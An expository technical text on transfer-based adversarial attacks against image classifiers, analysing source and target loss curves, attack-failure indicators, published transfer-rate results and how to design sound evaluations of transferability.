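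Clipping complicates the cosine similarity because a pixel at its limit with an outward gradient has the same sign at every step but does not change. The similarity is therefore worth computing twice, from the signs before clipping and from the actual changes to the image. The stationarity measure $c(x)$ is also useful. It requires almost no extra computation for the plain attack, which already has the necessary gradient, and one extra gradient per step for a transformed attack.

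### The shapes to expect

Under the plain attack, the source loss usually starts almost flat because cross-entropy is saturated. It then climbs steeply and levels off or hovers.

Under a transformed attack, the source loss should rise more slowly at first. Let $g$ be the gradient of the source loss at the current image and $h$ the gradient the attack computes through a transformed copy. For small steps, and ignoring clipping, the two attacks change the source loss by

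$$\text{plain: } \ \alpha \sum_i |g_i| \qquad\qquad \text{transformed: } \ \alpha \sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(h_i)$$

The second sum can't be larger than the first. If the signs of $g$ and $h$ agree on pixels that account for 70% of $\sum_i |g_i|$, the transformed step raises the source loss by 40% as much as a plain step would. If that share is below half, the source loss falls. A slow rise or a dip doesn't therefore mean that a transformed attack is stuck. The comparison only holds for two steps from the same image, so the transformed attack may still reach a higher source loss over a whole run.

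The source loss can also dip when the attack crosses a narrow peak, as in the earlier one-pixel example. In both cases, the averaged transformed loss should keep rising while the source loss falls. If both losses fall, the step was probably too large or the draw of transformations was unrepresentative.

The transformed loss computed from one draw per step is jagged because each new draw changes the function. If the loss varies roughly normally between draws with a standard deviation of 2, and its average rises by 0.5 per step, the curve will still fall at about 43% of steps. Averaging each point over 50 fresh draws reduces this to about 11%. Reusing the same 50 draws at every step removes most of the remaining noise, because a draw that gives a high loss at one step usually does so at the next.

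With a transformation probability of 0.5, the one-draw curve also jumps because some steps transform the image and others don't. Resizing often weakens an adversarial image, so the loss will tend to be higher at steps that skip the resizing. Averaging over many photographs smooths the curve only if each photograph gets its own draw.

After the first step, the norm equals the step size α, except at pixels near black or white. If every later step repeats the first, the norm grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$, so ten steps of 1.6 give a norm of 16. If successive steps are unrelated, the norm grows only with $\sqrt{t}$, and the same ten steps give about 5.1. If the target loss keeps rising after the norm has levelled off, the attack must be finding a better direction.

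If an attack alternates between two images, the cosine similarity between successive actual changes to the image is −1. In the attacks that Zhu and colleagues tracked, more than half the pixels were reversing by the end, which puts the similarity slightly below zero. A transformed attack should have a lower similarity than the plain attack even on a smooth slope, because two random draws of the transformation give different gradients at the same image. Comparing the gradients from two draws before updating the image shows how much of the disagreement comes from the transformation.

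If the usual explanation is right, the source loss under the plain attack should level off with $c(x)$ near zero, and the target loss should level off or fall. Under the transformed attack, the averaged transformed loss and the target loss should both keep rising.

### Diagnosing a faulty attack

Several faults leave recognisable marks on the curves of a plain attack.

| What the curves show | Likely fault | Check |
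|---|---|---|
| Source loss still rising at the last step | Too few steps | Continue with the same step size |
| Source loss level, similarity near −1, $c(x)$ well above zero | Steps too large | Continue from the best image with smaller steps |
| Source loss rising slowly, norm far below the budget | Steps too small | Use larger steps |
| Norm stuck at zero | Gradient missing or rounded to zero | Compute the gradient from rescaled logits |
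| Source loss erratic even with tiny steps | Misleading gradient | Average gradients, or search without them |
| Source loss falling from the first tiny step | Wrong sign or label in the program | Compare with the predicted rise, $\alpha\sum_i \lvert g_i\rvert$ |

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks like these into six automatic tests. Their purpose was to find defences that looked strong only because someone had attacked them badly. An indicator fires under the following conditions:

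1. Unavailable gradients: the gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it.
2. Unstable predictions: at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001, the loss differs from its original value by at least 10% on average.
3. Silent success: the final image does not fool the model, but an earlier one did.
4. Incomplete optimisation: the best loss so far is still improving near the end.
5. Transfer failure: the image fools the source model but not the target.
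6. Unconstrained attack failure: the attack fails even with no perturbation budget.

The fourth indicator reads the loss curve directly. Let $B_t$ be the highest loss reached up to step $t$ of a run with $n$ steps. (Pintor and colleagues write the attack as a minimisation, so their curve goes down.) The indicator measures what share of the total rise came in the last $k$ steps:

$$D = \frac{B_n - B_{n-k}}{B_n - B_0}$$

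They set $k$ to 10 and treat a run as incomplete if $D$ is at least 1%.

One of their cases was a defence that combines several networks trained to differ from one another. Its original evaluation used ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031, on a 0–1 pixel scale. A pixel could move at most 0.030, even if every step went in the same direction, and a single reversal would reduce that to at most 0.024. The defended model labelled 48% of 100 test images correctly. The fourth indicator was triggered for every image, and when Pintor and colleagues raised the number of steps to 100, accuracy fell to 0%.

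The longer run proves the fault, but the indicator is hardly evidence of it. With $n$ and $k$ both equal to 10, $B_{n-k}$ is the starting loss, so the numerator and denominator are the same and $D$ is 1 whenever the attack makes any progress. $D$ would also have been 1 for an attack that had converged after three steps. Most transfer attacks also take ten steps, so applying the test to them requires a smaller $k$ or a longer run.

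The indicator is more informative about another of their cases, a defence that detects adversarial images. The original attack took 50 steps, and $D$ averaged 0.17. A perfectly straight loss curve would give 0.20, so the loss was still rising almost as fast at the end as on average over the run. The attack had used the raw gradient, which was tiny, instead of sign steps. With sign steps and 100 iterations, accuracy fell from 77% to 1%.

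The second indicator distinguishes masked gradients from too few attack steps. It flagged a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss jump as the image changes. The average relative change in loss was 41%, compared with 2% for an ordinary network. Pintor and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, took more steps and kept the best image from each run, which lowered the defence's accuracy from 67% to 9%.

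Keeping the best image corrects an error that Pintor and colleagues found in four widely used libraries. The PGD attacks in CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks returned the last image even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. On the defence just described, this discarded a successful image in 23% of cases. When AutoAttack fails on the source model, it returns the original photograph, which a transfer experiment then records as a failure to transfer, although the attack never produced a perturbation to test. The best image is also harder to choose for transfer, because the image with the highest source loss need not have the highest target loss, and saving the whole path avoids choosing in advance.

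The fifth indicator adds nothing in a transfer experiment, since it only restates the result that needs explaining. The fourth can miss steps that are too large because, like the curves of Croce and Hein, it uses the best loss so far. In one of their reference runs, Pintor and colleagues attacked an ordinary network with 100 steps of 0.03, each nearly the whole budget, and no indicator fired. The attack fooled the network on every image, which was enough for their purpose but doesn't show that the attack reached a maximum. They also warn that a run in which no indicator fires may still have faults that the indicators don't cover.

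### A published curve for targeted attacks

Studies of the number of steps in transfer attacks often plot success rates instead of losses. Dong and colleagues did this, as did Byun, Cho and colleagues in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022). *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), which introduced RAP, opens with loss plots, but they are one-dimensional sketches of the idea. Mądry and colleagues and Croce and Hein plotted measured losses, but only for the model under attack.

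Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, did measure the loss of a transfer attack step by step. They studied targeted attacks, whose loss goes down as the attack succeeds. They compared three losses:

- cross-entropy for the chosen class;
- Po+Trip, an earlier loss designed to keep the gradient from shrinking as the attack nears its goal;
- the logit loss, which is simply the chosen class's logit with a minus sign.

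The curves are averages over 100 images, for attacks computed on ResNet-50 and meant to transfer to DenseNet-121. Zhao and colleagues divided each curve by its value at the first step, so the plot shows relative changes. Cross-entropy quickly approached zero. Po+Trip oscillated slightly but stayed almost unchanged. The logit loss kept falling, and the logit of the chosen class reached a very high value. The attacks combined momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, but the plot does not separate the source loss from the transformed loss and has no curve for the target loss.

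Their transfer rates come from 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16 and a step size of 2. An attack succeeds if the target model gives the chosen label. The table shows the success percentages with ResNet-50 as the source model.

| Target and loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| DenseNet-121, Po+Trip | 26.7 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
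| DenseNet-121, logit loss | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| VGG-16, Po+Trip | 18.8 | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| VGG-16, logit loss | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |

Earlier studies had usually stopped targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer. At that point the three losses look nearly equal against DenseNet-121, but after 300 steps the logit loss is 30 percentage points ahead of cross-entropy. Stopping early can also reverse the ranking of two losses. When Zhao and colleagues attacked several similar networks together, Po+Trip led cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but trailed it by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

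Together with the loss curves, these figures show that a flat loss curve is a poor guide to transfer. The Po+Trip loss barely changed over the run, yet its transfer rate to DenseNet-121 doubled between 20 and 100 steps. The cross-entropy loss was soon close to zero, but its transfer rate also kept rising.

More steps did not improve transfer from every source. With VGG-16 as the source and cross-entropy as the loss, the transfer rate to ResNet-50 was 0.7%, 0.4% and 0.6% after 20, 100 and 300 steps. With the logit loss, the rate rose from 3.3% after 20 steps to 11.2% after 300.

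### Why the logit loss keeps improving

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to vanishing gradients. As the probability $p_a$ of the chosen class approaches 1, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to that class's logit, $z_a$, shrinks to zero, while the derivative of the logit loss stays at −1.

That can't be the whole explanation, because normalised momentum and sign steps ignore the size of the gradient. Written out for the whole image, the gradient of cross-entropy is

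$$\nabla J = (1-p_a)\Big(-\nabla z_a + \sum_{j \ne a} q_j \nabla z_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_a}$$

The factor $1-p_a$ changes only the gradient's length, so in exact arithmetic it would have no effect on the attack, though rounding errors can matter when the factor is very small. The direction of the bracketed term also differs from that of the logit loss, because cross-entropy also lowers the logits of the other classes, especially the strongest ones, which may depend on the source model.

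Zhao and colleagues' comparison of the logit loss with the Carlini–Wagner loss supports this reading. The Carlini–Wagner loss rewards the gap between the chosen class's logit and the highest other logit. Without a cap on the gap, its gradient doesn't vanish as the chosen class's probability approaches 1, but this loss still did consistently worse than the logit loss. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pushing other classes down is unnecessary and may interfere with raising the chosen one.

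*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the test of the logit loss and averaged five runs. Transfer rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 were 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8% after 20, 100 and 300 steps, close to the original figures. Runs of 300 steps have since become common in work on targeted attacks. Byun and colleagues used 300 steps for an attack that computes gradients on pictures of the image printed on three-dimensional objects, as did Wang and colleagues in their 2026 benchmark.

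### Two hundred steps against defended models

Long untargeted attacks give more mixed results. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* extended its transformed momentum attack on Inception-v3 to 200 steps, with a step size of 1.6 in one run and 16 in another. Transfer to the defended networks rose and then fell.

The researchers attribute this to how closely the models' loss surfaces match. They say the attack first finds a point that works on both the source and the defended models, and later overfits the source. Testing this would require plotting the source and target losses, but their curves show only success rates.

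They also made pictures of the part of each update that clipping removes. With steps of 1.6, clipping starts at the eleventh step, since ten steps can use up the budget but not exceed it. The clipped part grew during the run and settled into a fixed pattern, which the researchers take as a possible balance between the gradient and the clipping. If clipping stops a pixel at every step, that suggests, but doesn't establish, that the pixel meets the condition for a local maximum, because the condition concerns the current gradient and this attack steps along a running total of past gradients.

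The total matters in long runs because the decay factor was 1, so every past gradient keeps its full weight. If a pixel's normalised gradient is +1 unit for 100 steps, it takes another 100 steps at −1 unit to bring the total back to zero. A late plateau in such a run could therefore come from momentum holding pixels in place. Plotting the similarity between successive raw gradients, before momentum is applied, would help show whether it does.

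When the researchers added input dropout, which sets randomly chosen pixels to zero before each gradient computation, the transfer rate to the defended networks was 15.5 percentage points higher after 200 steps than after ten. The decline was therefore not an inevitable result of taking many steps.

Gubri and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the target without any defences or input transformations. When they attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with I-FGSM, transfer reached its maximum at around 50 steps for all eight targets. When the attack cycled through their 40 saved models, this was still true for ResNet-family targets, but transfer to Inception-v1 and Inception-v3 was already falling by 50 steps. Such a late decline may mean that the best stopping point differs between targets, which an attacker can't see from the source loss. It doesn't mean that the source is poor, since the saved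 models transferred far better overall than the ordinary ResNet-50.

*Face-Off* (2020), a study of face recognition, compared 100 and 800 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack and found that the longer runs transferred better. This result is weak evidence about where a sign-step attack on cross-entropy would peak, because the Carlini–Wagner attack uses a different loss and limits the perturbation's Euclidean length.

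### Errors of reading

A common error is to compare values of different functions. A source loss of 20 under the plain attack is not necessarily better than an averaged transformed loss of 12 under DI-FGSM, because the plain attack's images might score only 5 on the transformed loss. The logit loss and cross-entropy are not comparable either. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the logit loss by 5 but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the cross-entropy, unchanged.

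The problem also arises within a single attack if its loss has several terms. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a reward for cosine similarity between the model's features on the whole image and on a part of it. The paper reports that combining this reward with the logit loss helps only slightly, and attributes this to the logit loss growing without limit while cosine similarity is bounded. A curve of the sum would mostly show the logit term, so each term needs its own curve.

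Dividing a curve by its first value puts different losses on one scale, but the result then depends heavily on how small that first value was. In the two-class example used earlier, an image with a lead of 10 for the true class has a loss of 0.000045, and one with a lead of 5 has a loss of 0.0067. If an attack raises both losses to 5, the first grows about 110,000-fold and the second about 750-fold.

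Averages over images can mislead even without rescaling, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose that between steps 10 and 20, the target loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8 on 90 images and rises from 10 to 30 on ten others. The mean rises from 1.9 to 3.7, although the attack has become less effective on 90% of the images. The median would show the fall, so it is safer to plot the median and quartiles, along with the share of images whose loss has risen since an earlier step. The probability and rank of a class, which Zhao and colleagues also report, are bounded and so less sensitive to a few extreme images.

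Runs with different step sizes are hard to compare at the same step number. With a budget of 16 and a step size of ε/T, a pixel can have moved by 8 after five steps of a ten-step run, but only by 4 after five steps of a twenty-step run. The longer run tends to look worse at that point because it has moved less. Plotting the loss against the distance $\alpha t$ as well as the step number $t$ shows how much of the difference comes from distance. With the same step size for every run length and no randomness, a single long run contains all the shorter ones.

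The success rate can also level off long before the loss does, and this plateau hides differences between attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-50 using 5,000 photographs and a budget of 16. PGD, which took 40 steps of 2, and the diverse-inputs attack both fooled the source model every time. But the transfer rate to VGG-16 was 40.9% for PGD and 76.3% for diverse inputs, and the rates to Inception-v3 were 12.2% and 43.5%. A plot of source success would show both attacks ending at 100%, and would not show their losses on the source or target models.

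## Why equal source loss can go with different target loss

The source loss curve of a ten-step attack records the source model's loss on the original photograph and on the image after each step, eleven values in all. The target loss on the same images comes from a different function, and the source values place no limit on it. Anyone who infers transfer from the curve must assume that the two models are similar in the relevant way, and cannot test that assumption from the curve.

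A target model's loss under one attack doesn't determine its loss under another. Suppose an image has four pixel values, the source loss has gradient (4, 1, 1, 1) everywhere, and the target loss has gradient (4 + k, 1 − k, 1, 1) everywhere for some number k. If an attack raises all four values by one unit, both losses rise by 7, whatever k is. A second attack raises the first, third and fourth values by one unit and lowers the second by one unit. It changes the source loss by 5 and the target loss by 5 + 2k, which is 11 if k is 3 and −1 if k is −3. Two target models can therefore have the same loss curve as the source under the first attack, while the second attack works on only one of them.

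### The first-order calculation

A small perturbation $d$ changes a model's loss by approximately the dot product of $d$ with the gradient. If $g$ is the source model's gradient and $h$ the target's, then

$$\Delta J_{\text{source}} \approx g \cdot d, \qquad \Delta J_{\text{target}} \approx h \cdot d$$

Let $g$ be (4, 1, 1, 1) and $h$ be (1, −2, 2, 1). The table compares three perturbations that each move every pixel value by ε.

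| Perturbation | Change in source loss | Change in target loss |
|---|---|---|
| ε(1, 1, 1, 1) | +7ε | +2ε |
| ε(1, −1, 1, 1) | +5ε | +6ε |
| ε(1, 1, −1, 1) | +5ε | −2ε |

FGSM computes the first perturbation on the source. It has the highest source loss of the three, but it raises the target loss by only a third as much as the second. The second differs only in lowering one pixel value that the first raises, which reduces the source loss by 2ε and increases the target loss by 4ε. The second and third perturbations have equal source loss, but the second raises the target loss while the third makes the target more confident in the true class. All three have the same norm, so perturbation size does not explain these differences.

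A real image has far more dimensions in which such differences can arise. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the perturbations that produce a given first-order rise in source loss form a flat surface of 150,527 dimensions, and the target loss can vary widely across it.

### Where the first-order picture fails

Both gradients change as the image moves, so a calculation from their values at the original photograph may be wrong for a budget of 16. Suppose that, because of curvature, the second perturbation raises the target loss by 6ε − ε² instead of 6ε, while the first still raises it by 2ε. The two increases are equal at ε = 4, and the first perturbation transfers better at larger budgets. A linear approximation can't predict this reversal because it ranks the perturbations the same way at every budget.

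Saturation of cross-entropy adds another error when the gradient is used to predict the rise in loss. With two classes, an attack that turns a lead of 10 for the true class into a lead of 10 for the wrong class raises the loss by about 10, but extrapolating from the nearly flat slope at the start gives a rise of only 0.0009. The gradient's direction at a photograph is therefore more informative than its size.

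For an attack in many small steps, one can apply the approximation again at each image. Ignoring clipping, the plain attack changes the target loss by about

$$\alpha \sum_t h(x_t) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g(x_t))$$

The two models' gradients therefore have to agree along the whole path. *S$^4$ST* (2024), a paper on targeted attacks, reports that agreement between models can break down quickly. It compared the internal features that a ResNet-50 source and a ConvNeXt target computed from the same adversarial images. Under a baseline attack without image transformations, the similarity between these features fell quickly and transfer was poor. Transformations preserved more of the similarity, and the paper found that the similarity reliably predicted transfer. Computing it requires access to the target's features, so it can help explain results, but an attacker who has only the source can't use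 it.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) defines transferability as the target loss on the finished image, analyses it with the linear approximation, and proposes three measures.

To first order, the size $S$ of the target's gradient $h$ limits how much any attack within a given budget can change the target's loss. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, $S$ is the Euclidean length of $h$. If it limits the change to each pixel, $S$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $h$.

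Gradient alignment, $R$, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$R = \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|_2\,\|h\|_2}$$

With a Euclidean budget of ε, an attack along $g$ raises the target loss by $\varepsilon S R$. In the four-pixel example, $S$ is 3.16 and $R$ is 0.36, so the loss rises by 1.15ε, or 36% of the rise from an attack along the target's own gradient.

The variability of the loss landscape, $V$, is the variance of the source loss at a given image across source models trained on different samples of data. Demontis and colleagues reason that if the loss changes a lot between training sets, its local maxima probably move too, so an attack that finds one of them may not transfer. This is close to the usual explanation, but they measured the variance of the loss, not the movement of its maxima.

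They tested the measures on images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9, and on Android apps that a classifier had to recognise as malware. For each learning algorithm, such as a support vector machine or a small neural network, they trained one version with strong regularisation, which favours a simple function, and one with little or none. Source and target models learned from separate sets of 5,900 digit images, and the whole digit experiment ran ten times. The results differed between the measures:

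- Gradient size predicted which version of a model was more vulnerable to attacks computed on the model itself, with p-values below 0.01 for all five algorithms tested on each dataset. It did not work across algorithms. One logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all but was not the easiest to fool.
- Alignment correlated significantly with how closely a perturbation made on the source resembled one made on the target. It also correlated with the target's error rate under transferred attacks relative to its error rate under direct ones.
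- Sources with lower variability transferred better on average. The strongly regularised version was the better source for every algorithm, with p-values below 0.01 on digits and of at most 0.02 on malware.

In separate experiments on poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data instead of altering a test image, higher variability was associated with better transfer for support vector machines.

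These measures mostly compare models rather than attacks. $S$ is the same for every attack on a given target. $R$, measured at the original photograph, is the same for every attack from a given source to a given target, so it can't explain why diverse inputs beat the plain attack between the same two networks. None of the three can be read from a source loss curve, because $S$ requires the target, $R$ requires both models, and $V$ requires several retrained sources. The gradient consistency that Jiang and Chen used needs only one source, but it doesn't measure agreement with any target.

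Many of the classifiers in these experiments were linear, and a linear approximation works best for such models. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, measured alignment between deep networks. They trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and used source models saved during training to attack fully trained targets. For every pair of source and target, higher gradient similarity went with lower target accuracy under attack. Similarity jumped after epoch 30, just as transfer improved, but in many pairs it stayed high when transfer later declined. A regression on similarity, its square, the curvature of the source loss and a constant for each source architecture explained 68% of the variance in target accuracy. Some of that explained variance comes from the constants, which only identify the source architecture.

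Miller and Vosoughi also take high curvature as a sign of local maxima, because momentum helped most on the sources with the highest curvature. This inference assumes momentum works by escaping local maxima, which is the claim in question.

Better gradient alignment does not guarantee much transfer. *RobustBlack* (2024) averaged gradient similarity over 1,000 ImageNet images and found that defended targets aligned better with defended sources than with ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. But adding a defended source improved the attacks by at most 6.42%, and the best success rate against the strongest defence was 12.5%. A small target gradient could explain the weak transfer, since the first-order rise depends on $S$ as well as $R$.

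### Rankings that change with the target

Yu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on 18 models and found that the ranking of the attacks often changed from one target to another. If the source loss determined transfer, the same attack would do best on every target. The table gives transfer rates, in percent, for six attacks that used ResNet-50 as the source. The skip gradient method gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, and linear backpropagation leaves out the nonlinear layers when it computes the gradient. Among the targets, the spiking network sends signals as discrete pulses, and the dynamic network classifies a shrunken image first and then cropped patches.

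| Target | PGD | Translation-invariant | Diverse inputs | Momentum | Skip gradient | Linear backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.9 | 31.2 | 76.3 | 62.0 | 85.4 | 91.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 43.5 | 27.6 | 42.5 | 55.6 |
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 3.8 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 21.6 | 15.2 |
| Spiking ResNet-34 | 53.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 | 76.0 | 63.9 | 79.3 |
| Dynamic ResNet-50 | 7.7 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 17.5 |

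All six attacks fooled the source model on at least 99.98% of images. The translation-invariant attack was the weakest of the six against VGG-16 and the strongest against the dynamic network. The diverse-inputs attack was more effective than the momentum attack on the first three targets and less effective on the other two. Since every target received the same images from a given attack, neither the source loss nor the perturbation norm can explain these reversals.

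Changing the source model can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against ViT-S/16, the translation-invariant attack did better than PGD when the source was ResNet-50, but worse when the source was another vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with a transfer rate of 39.8% compared with 57.6% for PGD.

How two attacks compare also depends on how the results for different targets are combined into one score. With ResNet-50 as the source, images made with linear backpropagation fooled an average of 8.29 of the 18 models (which include the source), compared with 7.74 for the skip gradient method. But 1.22% of the skip gradient method's images fooled all 18 models, compared with 0.52% for linear backpropagation.

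The ranking of attacks can depend on how long each one runs. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) compared targeted attacks on DenseNet-201. After 100 steps, an attack combining momentum with diverse inputs was slightly behind a rival, but it was nearly twice as fast per step and came out ahead when both ran for the same time.

### Designing a test of transfer

A sound test divides the models into three groups. The attacker computes gradients on source models, chooses the step count and other settings using validation models, and reports results on test models that were used for neither. The test models should include architectures that the other two groups lack, such as transformers if the sources are convolutional networks. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes a competition-winning attack that builds images on several source models and decides when to stop by checking them on a held-out validation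 ensemble, without access to the target model.

Choosing the step count on the same models used to report the transfer rate inflates that rate. If ten settings all have a true transfer rate of 50%, and each is tested independently on 1,000 photographs, the best of the ten will score about 52.4% on average by luck. The inflation is usually smaller for checkpoints from a single run because they share their photographs. Testing the chosen step count on new models and photographs avoids most of it.

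Source models need to be chosen just as carefully. According to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), evaluations that use only undefended sources greatly understate the threat. Letting the attacker choose between defended and undefended sources multiplied the expected loss of target accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet. Even retraining a source with new random weights can change which attacks transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) made 10,000 adversarial examples on each of two similarly trained sources and tested them on 100 target models. Attacks from the two sources had the same outcome in only about 80% of cases.

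Researchers should also state which images they count. Yu and colleagues start with photographs that all their source models label correctly, then count only adversarial images that fool the source. By this measure, an attack that reduces interactions between pixels transfers better from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 than momentum does, at 66.3% compared with 62.0%. But the first attack fooled ResNet-50 on only 92.8% of photographs, so it fooled both models on 61.6% of all photographs, compared with 61.9% for momentum. The published rate also leaves out images that fooled only VGG-16, which could put the first attack ahead again. It is safest to report the share of all correctly labelled photographs that the target mislabels after the attack, alongside the source success rate.

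Uncertainty comes from the choice of target models as well as the choice of photographs. Yu and colleagues used 5,000 photographs, so the standard error from sampling photographs is at most 0.7 percentage points for any one transfer rate, which makes small differences look reliable. But for attacks made on ResNet-50, diverse inputs beat momentum by an average of 16.2 points on the three other convolutional networks and by only 3.1 points on all 17 other models. If those 17 were independent draws from the models an attacker might face, the standard error of the 3.1-point average would be 1.8 points, so the lead could plausibly be zero. Several of the models are closely related, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

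To include both sources of error, one can draw photographs and families of target models at random with replacement, recompute the difference between the two attacks, and repeat this a few thousand times, using the same photographs and targets for both attacks in each draw. Counting every pair of models as an independent result would exaggerate the precision. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, averages over 2,000 photographs and 32 pairs of models, but the pairs in each comparison combine only four sources with eight targets. If the eight targets happen to be unusually easy to fool, all 32 results will be too high.

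### When higher source loss does go with better transfer

One could reply that the source loss must carry some information, since an attacker who has nothing else still fools other models. It does, and the first-order calculation shows how much. Split the target's gradient into a multiple of the source's gradient and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

$$h \cdot d = \frac{g \cdot h}{g \cdot g}\,(g \cdot d) + r \cdot d$$

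The first term is proportional to the rise in source loss and is positive whenever the source loss rises and the gradients have a positive cosine. The second term does not depend on the source loss. In the four-pixel example, the first term is 1.84ε and the second is 0.16ε for the perturbation ε(1, 1, 1, 1), while for ε(1, −1, 1, 1) they are 1.32ε and 4.68ε. Higher source loss therefore goes with higher target loss among perturbations whose second terms are similar, or when the models are similar enough that the remainder is small. Zheng and colleagues' bound likewise ties target error to source error only when the models differ little.

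A stronger version of the same attack often meets the first condition. Demontis and colleagues chose attacks that maximise the source model's confidence in the wrong class, rather than attacks that stop at the smallest successful change, because high-confidence attacks generally transfer better. An attack that rarely succeeds on its source model has few successes to transfer. *SCOOTER* covers attacks that don't limit the change to each pixel, and the two with limited transfer also had low success on the source.

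Zhang, Benz and colleagues make a direct comparison, measuring the average rank of the true class (higher for a stronger attack) instead of the loss. In the last row, the attack on cross-entropy also uses momentum, diverse inputs and gradient smoothing.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 (source) | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Carlini–Wagner loss | 390 | 15 | 19 | 5 |
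| Plain, cross-entropy | 753 | 34 | 41 | 8 |
| Plain, relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 72 | 81 | 13 |
| With additions, cross-entropy | 807 | 221 | 214 | 90 |

Relative cross-entropy is the paper's loss that subtracts the average over all labels. The three plain attacks rank in the same order on the source as on every target, including two not shown here. This pattern doesn't hold when the attack itself changes. The attack with additions is weaker on the source than the plain attack using relative cross-entropy, but much stronger on all the targets.

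Even within a single run, transfer does not always improve as the source loss rises. When Suya and colleagues used other models to attack an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the transfer rate peaked at around ten steps, while the source loss kept rising until the end of the run. In their targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, by contrast, most methods kept improving well past the usual 40 steps, even though success on the source models had reached 100% almost immediately. They advise against using either the loss or the success rate on the source models to decide when to stop.
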